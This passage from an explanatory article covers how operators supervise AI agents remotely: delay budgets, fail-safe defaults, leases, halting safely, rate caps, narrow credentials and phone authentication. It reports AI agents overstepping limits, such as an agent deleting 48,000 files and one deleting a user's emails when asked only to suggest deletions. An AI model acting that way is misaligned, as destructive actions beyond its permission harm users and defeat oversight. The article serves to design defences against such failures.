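During a 152-second delay, an agent that takes 100 actions an hour takes about four more. The delay hardly matters if those actions are edits on a branch, but an agent that deletes one email a second deletes 152 emails in that time.

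Counting actions can also mislead, because a single command can do a great deal. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) relays a September 2026 TechRadar report that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. On the budget above, the operator would have noticed the alert after 97 seconds, with well over 40,000 files already gone.

The operator accounts for 135 of the 152 seconds. Doubling the speed of delivery would save one second, while an alert clear enough to understand in half the time would save 20. Someone already looking at the session, as Yue was, skips the first three steps and needs only 55 seconds. Yue spent at least three minutes sending messages, but the last step failed.

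An intervention window as long as the average delay isn't long enough, because the operator will often be slower than average. Suppose the time to notice an alert varies at random around a mean of 90 seconds, following an exponential distribution (mostly short waits with a few long ones), and the other steps always take 62 seconds. For a window of *w* seconds, longer than 62,

$$P(\text{in time}) = 1 - e^{-(w-62)/90}$$

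| Intervention window | Chance of stopping the agent in time |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 48% |
| 152 seconds | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 93% |
| 10 minutes | 99.7% |

These figures assume that the operator is awake and can use the phone. If that is true only two thirds of the time, the chance of stopping the agent within five minutes falls from 93% to 62%. Notification studies give some idea of how quickly people look at their phones, but anyone designing a system for a team should measure that team's delays, including at weekends.

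The budget separates harms that an operator with a phone can prevent from those that need a limit set in advance:

| What the agent does | Time before the harm is serious | Can the operator stop it? | What helps if set up beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructures the wrong module | An hour | Yes | A separate branch |
| Rents 50 servers for a test | Minutes to hours | Usually, after some expense | A spending limit |
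| Trashes an email every second | Minutes | Partly | A trash folder that the agent can't empty |
| Deletes 48,000 files | Under two minutes | Rarely | A backup that the agent can't reach |
| Posts a customer list online | None | No | No access to the list |

An operator can usually stop harm that builds up over ten minutes or more. When harm is both fast and permanent, the phone mainly lets the operator find out afterward.

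### When nobody answers

If the operator is asleep or out of range, the system needs a fail-safe default that it carries out by itself. It can wait, continue, or stop when its permission runs out.

Claude Code handles unanswered prompts in three ways, depending on the question. Permission prompts wait for an answer. Some other dialogs close after five minutes, and the session continues with no action taken. An unanswered prompt about paid usage credits ends the agent's turn.

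Waiting is the right default for a permission prompt, because silence then never counts as consent. Its cost is the lost work. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *D* the damage it would do and *C* the cost of leaving the agent idle. Continuing without an answer makes sense on average only if

$$pD < C$$

Suppose the operator sleeps for eight hours, and the project loses two hours of progress if the agent waits until the operator wakes. Installing a testing library might have a one in 10,000 chance of causing ten hours of repairs. That is an expected loss of under four seconds, so the agent should continue. Deleting the column of backup phone numbers might have a one in 20 chance of causing 100 hours of repairs. The agent should wait, because the expected loss of five hours is more than the two hours lost by waiting.

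These chances are guesses, and nobody can estimate them well for an unfamiliar action. When the damage could be permanent, waiting is better even if the calculation slightly favours continuing. The default should be set for each action, since one session may contain both kinds of request. While an agent waits for an answer, it can often continue with parts of the task that don't depend on that answer.

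Waiting also has risks. Rented servers keep adding to the bill, and a database that the agent has locked stays locked for everyone else. The request can also become outdated. If the agent asks at 10:00 to delete an empty folder and the operator approves at 18:00, a colleague may have saved files there in the meantime. The software should therefore recheck the facts on the approval card just before it acts on a late approval, and ask again if they have changed.

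With the third default, called a lease, the operator gives permission for a fixed period, say 30 minutes, and the agent stops unless the operator renews it. Unlike waiting at a permission prompt, a lease limits unnoticed harm even if the agent never asks for permission. If the operator discovers the problem at the next renewal, an agent that takes 100 actions an hour will have taken at most 50 bad ones.

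The computer that runs the agent has to enforce the lease by its own clock. A remote server might be unable to reach the computer when the lease runs out, and a lost connection doesn't show whether the agent is still working.

Leases also create more prompts. Twenty agents with 30-minute leases would need 40 renewals an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and the operator would soon renew them by reflex. A single renewal for all 20 would cut this to two an hour, but it would show only that the operator is reachable. That is still useful, because an agent may reasonably do more while somebody can stop it.

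### Halting halfway through a change

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving the web shop's 31,904 backup phone numbers into a new table and deleting each old entry as it goes. If the operator stops it after 20,000, neither table will be complete, and the shop's software may fail with either one.

A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent stops partway through, the database discards the unfinished work. There is usually no equivalent for sending a series of emails or renting servers. An agent doing such tasks should work in small steps that each leave everything usable, and record each step it finishes.

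The operator then needs two stop commands. "Stop after this step" suits the phone-number task, though it lengthens the delay. If the agent takes a minute to reach a safe point instead of ten seconds, the delay budget grows from 152 seconds to 202. "Stop now" suits an agent that is deleting email, because stopping immediately saves the remaining messages. A phone could offer both commands and show what the agent is doing, so that the operator can choose between them.

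Restarting an agent after a halt can also repeat work. When an operator moves a Claude Code session to the background, the program may stop a command that is still running. According to Anthropic, the background session has no record that the command started, so the agent may run it again. Rerunning a code formatter is harmless, but rerunning a script that charges customers could charge them twice unless the script checks who has already paid.

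### Limits that make a late answer tolerable

When an operator can't respond faster, the designer can allow more time to intervene by delaying deletion. Deleted files or emails go to a trash folder for, say, 30 days, so the operator has weeks instead of seconds to restore them. This only works if the agent doesn't have permission to empty the trash.

The same idea works for outgoing email. In the model above, if a server holds each of the agent's messages for five minutes, an alert operator has a 93% chance of stopping a bad one. The delay matters little for a monthly report but would be irritating in a live conversation with a customer. The delay helps only if something draws attention to the bad message during those five minutes.

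Backups protect against deletions that bypass the trash, but any data added since the last backup is still lost. If the last backup is from 02:00 and the agent deletes the database at 14:00, the shop loses twelve hours of orders. The agent's credentials should not give access to the backups, and somebody should practise restoring one before an emergency.

Two kinds of limit control how much an agent can do before anyone looks. A rate limit slows the damage, and a cap ends it. If an agent does harm at a rate *r*, the operator takes a time *T* to stop it, and a cap allows at most *L*, then

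$$\text{harm} = \min(rT, L)$$

An agent limited to ten deletions a minute could delete about 25 emails in 152 seconds, but 4,800 while the operator sleeps for eight hours. A cap that makes the agent ask again after 50 deletions limits the loss to 50 emails however long the operator sleeps, even if no alert arrives. A legitimate clean-up of 5,000 emails would then need 100 approvals, so the operator should be able to raise the cap for a single task while at a desk. Spending limits work the same way, provided the company that charges the money enforces them.

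Agent software has some built-in limits. By default, OpenClaw runs at most eight subagents at a time, and each session can have five active ones, which can start subagents of their own down to a depth of five. Without the overall limit of eight, if every agent started five subagents, the five levels could in principle add up to almost 4,000. Claude Code stops background commands at their time limit when a session runs unattended, for instance in the cloud. It sets no such limit in a local session that someone is working in.

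Narrow credentials can prevent an action. Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to delete, which requires only read access to the inbox. If the agent had held a read-only credential, the email provider would have refused every deletion, whatever compaction did to her instruction. She would then have had to delete the emails herself or grant the agent wider access to delete an approved list. Similarly, an agent that fixes the profile page can work with a test copy of the database and have no password for the live one.

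Narrow credentials are less convenient, and some tasks require broad access. Operators may also misjudge what a credential allows, since permission to run a deployment script can amount to permission to do anything the script can do. The permission classifier can catch some of the unwanted actions that credentials still allow, but its decision can be wrong, unlike the email provider's refusal.

### Control of the phone itself

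A phone that can approve database changes gives its user access to the database. Anyone who has the phone while it is unlocked may be able to read the agent's transcript, approve its requests and give it new instructions.

Anthropic's Trusted Devices, an optional setting in beta, adds checks to Remote Control beyond an ordinary account login. The phone, browser or desktop app must be enrolled, which is possible only shortly after a full sign-in. If the sign-in is more than 18 hours old, the user must confirm their presence with Face ID, a fingerprint or a passkey before continuing.

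This protects against someone who has obtained a logged-in account session but can't complete a full sign-in. It protects less if a thief takes an unlocked, enrolled phone an hour after its owner signed in, because no new prompt appears until the 18 hours are up. In that case, the phone's own lock matters more. A stricter app could require a fingerprint before each approval that might do lasting damage, which would add a second or two.

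The owner of a lost phone can remove it on the account page, which revokes its credential immediately. On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can instead sign the person out everywhere. Neither step tells the agent to stop, so the owner still has to stop it at the computer or from another enrolled device. When an administrator turns on the device requirement for an organisation, sessions that are already running remain exempt until they end.

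Remote Control's connection uses several short-lived credentials, each for a single purpose, which limits what an attacker could do with a stolen one. These credentials secure the link between phone and computer but don't restrict what the agent can do with its own passwords once it has an instruction.

Strict authentication can delay an emergency stop. An operator whose phone has died can't immediately switch to a colleague's, because Trusted Devices requires a sign-in and enrolment before that phone can show or steer the session. If this takes a minute, an agent deleting one email per second will delete 60 more. A wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong approval, so an app could let any enrolled device stop an agent without a fresh sign-in and keep the stricter checks for approvals and new instructions. Someone who stole an enrolled phone could then interrupt the work, which is another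 reason to build agents that can halt safely.
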